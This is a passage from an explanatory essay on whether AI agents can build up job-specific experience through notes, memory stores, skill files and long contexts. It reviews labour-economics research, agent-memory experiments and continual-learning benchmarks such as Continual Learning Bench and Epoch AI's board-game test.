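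A larger problem is that pay may not track learning at all. *The Returns to Seniority in France* (Beffy, Buchinsky and colleagues, 2006) found small returns to tenure, and returns close to zero for some education groups, using a model that had given quite large returns for the United States. This difference more likely comes from how the two countries set pay than from French workers learning so much less at work.

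Wages probably understate the value of local knowledge. Someone who knows every oddity of one company's billing system cannot sell that knowledge to another company, so the employer has little need to pay for it. Wages can also overstate that value, because some firms promise rising wages to keep people from leaving.

Studies that look directly at productivity find a larger effect of tenure. Theodoropoulos and Singleton describe a survey in which managers of Danish firms judged that productivity rises faster with tenure than wages do, and that earlier experience elsewhere is an imperfect substitute for tenure. These are impressions, but they come from the people who decide whom to keep. A Belgian study that estimated firms' output also found that longer tenure raises productivity, with diminishing returns. The effect was stronger in capital-intensive, routine and less complex work, the opposite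 of what one might expect if tenure mattered most for subtle judgement.

### What a worker can take to the next firm

A firm that loses an experienced accountant can hire another who already knows accounting and lacks only the local knowledge. A return to tenure therefore overstates the value of local knowledge if it includes skills that the worker could use elsewhere.

Much of the value workers gain from time on the job may be skill specific to their industry rather than to one employer. *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* reports that, in American data, the wage gain from years with one employer almost disappears after accounting for total experience in the industry, although the result varies by occupation. Derek Neal's 1995 study of people who had lost their jobs found a similar pattern. Those who found work in the same industry kept a large part of the wage gain from their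 old tenure, while those who changed industry lost much more of it.

Hoeck studied workers who changed firms and found that they kept about a third of the wage gain from their tenure at the old one. Changing industry or occupation made no difference to how much they kept, which is hard to reconcile with Neal's study, where it mattered. Some of the gain they lost will reflect knowledge specific to the old firm, and some may only be seniority pay.

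If industry experience explains most of the return to tenure, training already gives an AI instance much of what a long-serving employee knows. The wage studies don't measure how much the rest of that knowledge is worth on a particular piece of work.

### Maintainers and contractors on the same work

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has compared the maintainers of one of its own code repositories with outside contractors. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests for a fix or an improvement) from the repository, recorded how long the maintainers took to resolve them, then gave some of the same issues to contractors. METR's contractors are skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience. Maintainers scored the solutions from 0 to 1, where 1 meant they could accept the work as it stood.

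Splitting one issue into two produced four timed comparisons:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Reweight a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add comments across ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

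The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long, and one still handed in work that needed changes before anyone could use it. But these are only four comparisons from one repository, and in the third the contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task.

The ratios are also high largely because the tasks were short. In all four cases the contractor needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a constant multiple. Maintainers spent 235 minutes on the other half of the split issue, for which there is no contractor time. If a contractor needed 80 minutes more than that, they would take only about 1.3 times as long. Four cases are too few to show whether the extra time is fixed, and the contractor who scored 0.25 would have needed longer to do the job properly.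 Even so, it would be a mistake to estimate an outsider's time on a month-long project by multiplying the maintainer's time by 18.

Some of the gap also came from gaps in general technical knowledge rather than local knowledge. Contractors had to ask what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data) and remind themselves what bootstrapping meant in statistics. A contractor who already knew both would have been faster on the first day. The comparison also measures outsiders when they are slowest. A contractor who stayed for 20 issues would not have to get oriented again for each one, but an AI instance without notes would.

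Maintainers were also faster at judging the work, taking an average of 3.5 minutes to score a solution, compared with 8 for contractors. Their scores agreed more closely with one another, with correlations of 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. Maintainers seem to have learned, among other things, what their particular team will accept.

Kwa and colleagues also gave the issues to three AI models from 2024. The models knew the tools that had puzzled the contractors but struggled with the wider context of the codebase. They never fully succeeded at adding the comments, which maintainers had done in under five minutes. Overall, the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. The models are now far out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can have broad technical knowledge without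 understanding a particular codebase.

The ratio could be larger or smaller in other jobs. An agency nurse can do much of a shift on an unfamiliar ward because hospitals standardise much of the work. A diplomat or a sales manager may depend on relationships that take years to build and can't be gained by reading.

### When a machine passes experience on

Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly studied what happened when the support agents got an AI assistant. The company introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021. It monitored each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on many customer conversations labelled by outcome, giving more weight to chats by top performers.

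On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while agents with more than a year's tenure got no faster and their quality fell slightly. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 issues an hour in two months, compared with eight to ten months for the others. On many measures, agents with two months' tenure and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' tenure and no tool.

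Managers chose which agents got the tool, and those agents were already somewhat faster, so comparing the groups directly could overstate the tool's effect. But agents who received it in their fifth month had been improving at the same rate as those who never did, and they improved faster after they got it. A small randomised pilot gave similar results to the main study.

The tool probably learned in training what good agents do and passed it on through its suggestions. For example, top performers ask more questions before they propose a fix, though many of them probably couldn't have written that down as a rule. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. During outages, agents who had used the tool for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely but not among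 those who had mostly ignored them, so agents had learned some of that experience themselves. These estimates are noisy because outages were rare.

This result counts against the claim that experience cannot be passed on. The transcripts contained several months' worth of learning in this job, and a model could extract it without anyone having to explain it. Some of that learning was specific to one company, since the chats were about its products. However, the developer extracted it by changing the model's weights, so the result does not show that written notes would have worked.

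The job was also unusually suitable because thousands of people did nearly the same work, the company recorded every word, and each chat had a measurable outcome. In the earlier calculation about training skills in advance, n would be very large. A firm's only tax specialist leaves no such record. Even with this much data, the gain in speed was largest for moderately rare problems, at 14%, and the tool made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic. The tool also only assisted human agents, who followed 38% of its suggestions on average, so the study does not show that the model alone could have replaced someone with six months' experience.

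The best agents had little to gain from a tool trained on their own habits. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which studied customer service at Alibaba, found signs that an AI assistant can disrupt how top performers work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noticed that the top agents in their study followed the tool's suggestions more over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Those conversations went back into the tool's training data. The tool showed no decline during the study, but if the best agents stop working out their own answers, later versions will have less to learn from when a new kind of problem appears.

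## Can notes, memory stores and long contexts replace learning?

The AI assistant that sped up new support staff learned from other people's experience through training, which changed its weights. An agent with frozen weights can carry experience forward only as text. Its harness can keep the full history in the context window or shorten it by compaction. The agent can read instruction files at the start of a session, search a memory store, or open a skill file that lists the steps for a type of task. Between sessions, another process can review the records and reorganise the notes. Most systems combine several of these methods, and a lesson can get lost in any of them.

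### One client's invoice rule

Suppose an AI instance prepares invoices for an engineering firm. One client, a port authority, rejects invoices without a purchase order number, except those for emergency repairs. Emergency repairs have no purchase order, so their invoices must instead name the officer who authorised the work. The instance leaves the number off an ordinary invoice, and the port sends it back.

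The instance may never find out about its mistake. A busy bookkeeper might just add the number and resend the invoice without telling the instance.

If the bookkeeper does explain the rule, the instance can apply it for as long as the full history fits in the context window. After that, compaction may drop a remark about one client. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a measurement in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some constraints on behaviour. Compaction also covers only one agent's conversation, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) points out, so it doesn't help the instance that handles the port's next invoice.

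A note can reach that other instance, but the first one has to judge that the rule will matter again. Newer models are much better at this. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers experiments on such judgements, and 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, gives the results. In one, Claude models played the game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files, including one for every battle and every item it picked up, and had won one badge (a marker of progress). Fable 5, from 2026, had nine files and four badges. It left out anything the screen shows every turn, such as its position, and kept plans and rules that would otherwise have been lost. Fable 5 is also a better player in other ways, so the badges do not measure note-taking alone.

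The instance can also write down the wrong lesson. The note "Always include a purchase order number for the port" leaves out the exception for emergency repairs, so it will hold up the next invoice for one. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then noted this as the thing to do after three failures. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

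The note can then go in the instruction file or in a memory store. Every session loads the instruction file, so every later instance sees the rules in it, but a file with rules for every client would be long. 机器之心 cites Anthropic's warning that Claude follows instruction files less reliably as they get longer. A mistake in the file also reaches every session. Most notes therefore belong in a memory store, which Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes as a set of files that several agents can share. A company can make one store read-only for everyone and let agents write to another, and a log records which session each note came from.

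A memory store helps only if later instances look in it. In another of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and check its guesses about past errors nearly doubled its score. The search also has to find the right file. An instance billing for "crane inspection, berth 4" might miss a relevant note about purchase orders because it didn't search for that term.

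Even a correct note that the agent finds can do harm if the port changes its rule, because without the note the agent might have asked. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a study in which an agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21 after facts had changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

### A test on repeated bank requests

Tablan and colleagues measured most of this chain at once. They used 97 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, set at a simulated bank. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and makes changes to a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The agent attempted every task four times, attempting all 97 once before repeating any.

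In one condition, the agent kept nothing between attempts. In another, it found out only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store it could search on later attempts. Its weights stayed the same throughout.

Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with the verdict alone and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 24.8% without memory and 39.7% with corrections. The agent without memory could already search the policy documents, so the gain came from the notes. With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth.

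That is a large improvement, but Sonnet 5 still failed 49 tasks at the fourth attempt, even though it was given the right answer after each earlier failure. Mistral Large failed 74. When it solved a task with corrections, it solved that task again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. The figure was 88% when it was told only whether its answer was right, perhaps because the tasks it solved that way were easier.

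Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent did more than look up stored answers, because the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time and the agent has to recognise when a rule applies. Each model also did better when it read the store that the other had built, which suggests that a model could use rules it had not written. But lessons from one task did not noticeably help with another. When the agent first tried the last tasks, the store already held rules from most of the others, yet first attempts still went about as well as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being largely unrelated. The result applies very well to the port authority's rule, which covers a recurring situation with a definite answer, but it is little evidence that an agent gets better at bookkeeping in general.

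The test also gave correct feedback every time. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

### Skill files and how they mislead

A skill file is a longer note about how to do a kind of task. It has a name, a short description and a list of steps, and may come with example documents or scripts. The agent first sees only the name and description, and opens the rest if the skill seems to apply. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025 and handed it to a foundation in October 2026. People still write most skills by hand. The engineering firm might have a skill file for billing public bodies, with a step for checking each client's rules.

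Skills can also come from an agent's successful runs. Chalef and colleagues, whose company Zep sells a service for this, had a strong model solve tasks and turned its verified runs into skills. Three weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without these skills, and their success rates were 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points higher with them. Most of the gain was on tasks the strong model had solved, and the main tests did not include new tasks.

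Agents have difficulty writing useful skills for themselves. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised task completion by 16.2 points, while skills that agents generated for themselves didn't measurably help. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from checking each claim in a skill against automatic tests of the agent's work and withdrawing claims that later tests contradicted. On 166 tasks in related groups, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 44.0% to 65.7%, while its estimated cost per task rose from $0.19 to $0.80. The smaller Haiku 4.5 fell from 37.3% to 28.9%, so a weak model may be worse off with elaborate notes than with none. The method also needs tests that give quick, detailed feedback, which offices rarely have. For example, a port might not reject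 an invoice until three weeks after it was sent.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for cases in which a skill made an agent perform worse. They ran Opus 4.6 on the same task with a skill, with no skill, or with a different skill on the same topic, and confirmed 307 such cases. In 125, the agent failed a task that it passed in the comparison run. In the other 182, it passed both times, but the skill more than doubled either the time it took or the number of tokens it used.

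Only 2 of the 125 failures came from a skill that didn't apply to the task. In 86, the skill was relevant but led the agent to get a required part of the work wrong, leave it out, or run out of time. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent left the result as a fraction, so its values were 100 times too small. In another case, a skill's example showed how to make only some settings adjustable, and the agent left out the others. An invoice skill whose only example is an ordinary job could cause a similar mistake on the invoice for an emergency repair.

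These counts don't show how often skills do harm, because Dong and colleagues looked for failures, and in 87 of the 125 cases they compared one skill with another. But they cite a benchmark in which even curated skills lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

### Dreaming

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic launched dreaming, a scheduled review of past work for its hosted agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) presents it as a way for agents to improve themselves. According to the documentation page, Anthropic's *Dreams*, in each dream a Claude model reads one existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries and adding any patterns it has found. The old store is unchanged, so a company using the agents can inspect the new one and discard it. The company can also let dreaming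 update the notes automatically. A dream takes from minutes to a few hours, and its cost rises roughly in line with the number and length of the sessions.

The weights do not change, so the next morning's instance is the same model with different files to read.

The transcripts can come from many agents. Suppose three instances have each sent the port one invoice without a purchase order number. The port returned two and accepted the third, which was for an emergency repair. No instance could see a pattern from its own invoice, but a model that reads all three transcripts might work out both the rule and the exception, even if nobody explained them. So dreaming can recover a lesson that no instance wrote down, but only if the evidence is in the transcripts, which don't include mistakes the bookkeeper fixed without telling an instance.

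A dream can also correct a bad note. The evidence here is one example that Anthropic chose from the Pokémon experiment. Claude had recorded that a landmark building was on the east side of a mountain, when it was on the west. It kept walking the wrong way and falling down a ledge it could not climb back up, and it never reached the next city. When Anthropic ran a dream on those notes, Claude compared them with the session record and corrected the error. With the corrected notes, it crossed the mountain and reached the city.

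A larger test used about 350,000 internal documents from a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over as many as 128 sessions of "dreaming", Claude instances wrote and corrected a wiki about the documents, and then Claude answered 25 questions. Using only the wiki, Claude met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after 128. It met 53% by searching the documents without a wiki, and 61% by using both. The wiki helped most when an answer required piecing together several files, and made no clear difference when one search could find the answer.

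Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that agents do better by searching their own raw logs than by using specialised memory systems, and that for strong models dreaming adds no benefit beyond the logs. These results come from the major memory benchmarks. Tablan and colleagues observe that well-known benchmarks of this kind test whether a system can recover a fact from earlier in a long interaction, which would favour plain search. The two findings may therefore be compatible.

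According to Anthropic, agents from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, completed about six times as many tasks in Harvey's tests once they had dreaming. A completion rate can rise sixfold only if it starts below 17%, so without dreaming these agents were failing at least five times in six. They remembered, among other things, workarounds for particular file types and tools. A few such notes can help a lot when the same obstacle stops most of the work.

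### When rewriting makes notes worse

Agents can keep refining their notes to turn individual experiences into general knowledge, as people do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this often helps at first and then makes performance worse. They had GPT-5.4 go repeatedly through 19 puzzles it had already solved without notes. The model was given the correct solutions and updated its notes after each puzzle. Its accuracy with those notes fell from 100% to about 54%. When it instead wrote its notes in a single pass over all 19 puzzles, accuracy stayed at 100%.

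Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved inflates its starting score. Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles, which is probably a fairer measure of the harm. The average score on that set fell from 58.5% with no notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

They then varied what the model could do when it updated its notes:

| What each update allows | Accuracy afterwards |
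|---|---|
| Rewriting existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adding notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting notes, without editing them | 64.0% |
| Only adding notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeping the raw records and writing no notes | 76.6% |

The raw records did best. Each rewrite loses some detail, and the next rewrite starts from that less detailed version. The model lumped together puzzles that needed different methods and dropped the conditions under which a lesson held. In the invoice case, it might merge the port's rule with a similar one from a city council into "public bodies need a purchase order number" and lose the exception.

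With stronger models, the decline starts later but still happens. Zhang and colleagues gave agents full control over their own notes for 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without notes. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68%, which was below its score without notes.

Dreaming avoids part of this problem because the model can check its notes against the transcripts. The wiki kept improving over 128 sessions, and the original documents were available throughout. But a dream reads at most 100 sessions. If a busy firm ran one each week on that week's work, its older lessons would soon survive only as notes, which every later dream could rewrite. That would be closer to what Zhang and colleagues tested. Their puzzles also require abstract rules, which are easier to distort in a summary than simple facts such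 as a client's address.

### Are good notes enough?

One argument for notes is that a context window can hold many days' worth of them. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, any one task needs half of it, and every session loads all earlier notes. An instance that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each would take 50 days to fill the other half. If most of the notes just point to longer documents on disk, 1,000 tokens a day might be enough, and the space would last 500 days. By then there will be a newer model that can take over the notes and shorten them, whereas lessons fine-tuned into the old model's weights would have to be trained into the new one again.

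On this view, people need lasting changes in their brains because they can keep so little in mind at once. A model that can quickly read several books' worth of notes needs such changes less. It would get its local knowledge from notes and its general improvements from each new release. Developers could also train models to take better notes. One instance would do a task and write notes, and fresh instances would use them on similar and unrelated tasks. The training would reward notes that helped, and including unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note.

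The main objection is that much of a skilled worker's ability cannot be conveyed in writing, as in Patel's saxophone example. A bookkeeper with ten years at the firm may sense that an invoice is wrong before she can say why.

*Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from Engram, a company that works on AI memory, offers evidence for both sides. Engram gave models a fixed set of good notes and used reinforcement learning to train them to use the notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models outperformed frontier models that had the same notes. This supports the idea that training can make notes more useful. It also means that the notes alone did not provide a good deal of the necessary skill, such as knowing which notes to read and when to go back to the original documents, which the models learned through changes to their weights.

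The objection is weaker for skills common to many workplaces, because models learn much of them in training. Skills that are both hard to put into words and specific to one workplace are difficult to convey through notes.

So notes should work well for the port's invoice rule, the location of a file, the reason for a past decision, or a procedure with fixed steps and a clear sign of when to use it. They are less likely to be enough for recognising a suspicious transaction in one firm's accounts, judging how much a particular client will concede in a negotiation, or understanding a private codebase whose concepts build on one another. The same applies to Patel's macrophage slides. Speed that comes from practice is also hard to pass on in writing, although a model that already works faster than a person may not need it.

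Preferences fall in between. An editor may be unable to describe the style she wants but can supply corrected paragraphs, as Mowshowitz suggested to Patel. Zhang and colleagues found that raw records worked better than rewritten notes, which suggests that examples keep some of what rules leave out. If so, the best substitute for unwritten skill is often many examples in the context window.

### What long contexts cost

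Examples take up far more room than rules. Ten tasks a day at 500,000 tokens each come to five million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window five times. The documents in Anthropic's wiki test came to about 420 million tokens. An agent can search a collection of that size but can't fit it all in its context window.

Even a history that fits is expensive, because the model has to take the whole context into account at every step. If a session starts with h tokens of history and each step adds d more, then over n steps the model processes about

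n·h + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens of context. With 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each and no history, that comes to 9.9 million. Starting with 500,000 tokens of history brings it to 59.9 million, or about six times as much. Providers usually charge less for text that the model has already processed in an earlier step, which narrows the gap without closing it.

The extra length may do less harm to the quality of the work. When Zhang and colleagues padded a model's context to about 790,000 tokens, its accuracy changed by less than four points. Text that an agent treats as instructions, such as a skill, is riskier. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which a skill made the work more expensive. In 114 of them, the main reason was that the skill led the agent to do extra work, most often repeated testing. The length of the text was the main reason in only 46.

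The port authority needs only a line or two in the right file, which costs almost nothing. Fifty corrected passages of 1,000 tokens each would add 50,000 tokens to every step of an editing session, or five million over 100 steps. A publisher might pay for that when editing its most important writer, but perhaps not for every routine notice.

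## Do current AI agents get better with practice?

Notes and long contexts let an agent carry experience forward, but its work does not necessarily improve as a result. In 2026 several research groups built tests of whether it does. The agents tested in the middle of the year improved only modestly with practice, or not at all. By the end of the year the best agents improved clearly, at least at games that a person could practise in about a week.

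### Telling learning apart from ability

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because it may have been good at the work from the start. Suppose two agents each assess the same 40 insurance claims in a row, and an expert marks each assessment out of 100. The first agent averages 80 and the second 50. Fresh copies of both then assess the same claims, but with their memory wiped before each one, and average 78 and 30. The first agent is the better assessor, but experience raised its average by only 2 points, compared with 20 for the second.

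A score that rises over time isn't proof of learning either, since the later claims may just be easier. The run with wiped memory deals with this problem, because an easy claim raises the score in both runs. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two runs the gain:

gain = r_with − r_without

Here r_with is the average score with past experience and r_without is the average score on the same tasks with memory wiped. To compare systems that start from different levels, they divide by the room left for improvement, where r_max is the highest possible score:

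normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

The first agent's normalised gain is 2/22, or 9%, and the second's is 20/70, or 29%. Dividing by the room left to improve is fair to strong agents, since an agent that starts at 78 could never gain 30 points. But it also exaggerates tiny differences near the top of the scale, where going from 98 to 99 counts as a 50% gain. An insurer choosing between the two agents today should still pick the first, which scores higher.

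Gain also doesn't distinguish between kinds of learning. An agent that remembers where a file is can show the same gain as one that has become more skilled, so it matters what agents have to learn in each test.

### Six kinds of work with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built six series of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has obscure column names and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. Halfway through, the database changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other series cover fixing issues in one codebase, forecasting furniture sales, estimating patient survival from clinical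 studies, playing poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness, and tracking radio transmitters that fall silent for long periods. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

The best system was also about the simplest. It kept the full history in the context window, used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had a normalised gain of 25.4%. The same approach gained 19.5% with Claude Opus 4.7. For three of the models, the results allow a comparison between ways of keeping experience:

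| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE | Coding harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – | – |

With the notepad, the model rewrites its own notes as it works. Mem0 automatically extracts and stores facts, then retrieves the most relevant ones. ACE updates a "playbook" after each task. The coding harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, compact long histories.

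Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. ACE did much worse than the full history and cost more than three times as much, but Mem0 matched the full history on gain, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini, though within the margin of error. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the test's public leaderboard, has slightly different figures that put Mem0 ahead of the full history for GPT-5.4, at 22.4% against 18.9%. *SCLATE* (2026) also supports a milder conclusion. Over 346 rounds of another test, all ten models did better with every memory set-up than with no memory, but an added memory system scored below the harness's own memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. Some memory is therefore much better than none, but paying for a more elaborate kind may not improve results.

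The gains were also very uneven. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history learned quickly in sales forecasting and transmitter tracking. Transmitter tracking is mostly a test of remembering facts, because an agent with no memory cannot know about a transmitter that is currently silent. Scores on poker, the clinical studies and the codebase were nearly the same with and without memory. The codebase result is the most surprising, since METR's contractors lost more than an hour per issue to unfamiliarity with the code. A model may read code so fast that there is little time to save, or it may fail to reuse what it learned earlier. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

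A common failure was that agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. To study this, Asawa and colleagues looked separately at the first problem after each change in the environment, where only older knowledge can help. GPT-5.4 with its full history barely improved on these problems. Nearly all of its improvement came from meeting the same kind of problem repeatedly, so it would have to start again when conditions changed, such as when an office switches accounting software. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most knowledge but was slower to take in new information.

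The main weakness of these results is their age. Late in 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, all using models from the first part of the year or earlier. It also had no human scores, though work on them had begun for some of the tasks. Without those scores, it is hard to judge whether 25.4% is good or bad, because a person might capture 30% of the available improvement or 90%.

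### Does a second attempt count as learning?

The *Continual Learning Exam* of October 2026 is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 "ladders", each a series of five assignments in one job. An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 28 ladders.

That figure comes from a version of the test in which an agent that fails is told which broad category of requirements it missed and can revise its work and resubmit once. With only one submission per level, the same system cleared 42.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 27.0% to 40.2% with the second submission, and the median improvement across all 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

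This improvement is better described as correction than as learning. An agent told that its calculations are wrong can fix the faulty formula and pass without retaining anything for the next assignment. The ladder structure enlarges the effect, because an agent that passes its second assignment after a correction can attempt the third, fourth and fifth, which would otherwise count as failures, and it may pass them using abilities it already had. The agent may also learn something, because the harness can keep lessons from the feedback. If so, more of its first submissions should pass on later assignments of similar difficulty, but the comparison between the two versions does not isolate that.

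The CLE Team acknowledges that its comparison measures the combined effect of feedback and the extra attempt. It says that measuring what agents carry from one ladder to the next would require resetting the harness before each ladder and holding everything else fixed. The team reports no such run, so the Exam has no gain figure.

Selection alone could explain one of its results that looks like learning. With a single submission, the median system passed the second level on 50% of the ladders where it had passed the first, and the fifth on 75% of those where it had passed the fourth. Suppose an agent, without learning, passes 90% of levels on easy ladders and 30% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. It passes 60% of first levels. Most of the ladders still running are then easy ones, so it passes 75% of the second levels it reaches and 84% of the third. The CLE Team warns against reading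 the rise as evidence that later assignments are easier, and notes that few ladders remain by the last step.

The grading has the opposite effect, because an agent has to meet every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from about 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent that meets each item 98% of the time, independently, would pass 68% of first-level checklists and 47% of fifth-level ones. An agent could therefore learn a fair amount and still pass less often at later levels. The 47.7% is a useful measure of how well agents handle connected professional assignments, but it doesn't show how much the earlier assignments helped.

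In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) used a test called Trainee-Bench, in which agents work as interns in a simulated company. The agents did a set of tasks on one day, received feedback on the steps they had missed, wrote down lessons, and did the same kinds of tasks with different details the next day. Their scores fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The lessons tended to concern the exact step an agent had missed, and on the second day it often failed at a different one. The study did not include a second day without the lessons, so the new details may explain part of the small drop. Both models are also old, so the result is weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

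A more lasting finding from the same work is that GPT-4o could follow good advice but could not come up with it on its own. On a subset of hard tasks, hints from a person raised its score from 0.24 to 0.83, while its own attempts to learn added about 0.04.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes another test from the same year, AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues. AgentCL arranges tasks in coding, research and language reasoning into controlled sequences to see whether agents remember earlier work and can combine what they learned from different tasks.

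### Practice at an obscure board game

Epoch AI tested several generations of models on its own benchmark, EBR-bench. An agent repeatedly plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game, and scores up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because few people write about it, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and because good play needs long-term strategy and careful tactics. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

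The first results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the game 30 times without improving, and stayed far below an expert who had scored 20. The agents had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier only because they started higher, so comparing final scores alone would give the false impression that models had become better at learning.

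The agents made two kinds of mistake. First, they played carelessly, which the game penalises with "fatigue". Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds per day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds, and they did not get better at avoiding fatigue. Second, the agents explored very little. Players choose a deck before each game, and a strong deck may be able to score twice as much as a weak one, yet each model used its favourite type of deck in at least half of its practice games.

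Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. It raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more. Human hints had helped GPT-4o far more in the simulated office, probably because they simplified the planning of one task, while a guide to a board game still leaves hundreds of small decisions to the player. This somewhat supports Patel's view that instructions cannot replace practice, though these models did not improve with practice either.

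#### A stricter measure and a human comparison

Epoch AI changed its method at the end of July, and its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the new measure. In the standard run, an agent plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its score is the better of those two. In a comparison run, a fresh agent plays only two games and knows that it has to do well at once. The learning score is the difference between the two runs' scores. This is close to the gain defined above, but the agent in the short run can still take notes, so the comparison removes most, but not all, of the experience.

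Between 15 July and 15 August, 15 people played the game under similar conditions, through a text interface, for $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out. The best player reached all 21 objectives. Epoch AI recruited them from its staff's personal and professional networks, so they may not be typical. It also had to measure their learning differently, because a person cannot start again as a beginner. It used their score in the last two games minus their score in the first two. Since the first games did not count, people may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch AI thinks this effect is small, because the records show that people played their early games seriously.

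#### One card, and an audit

Scores then jumped with GPT-6 Astra. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's reports, Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. The best human player had found the same trick, but earlier models had used the card without recognizing what it could do.

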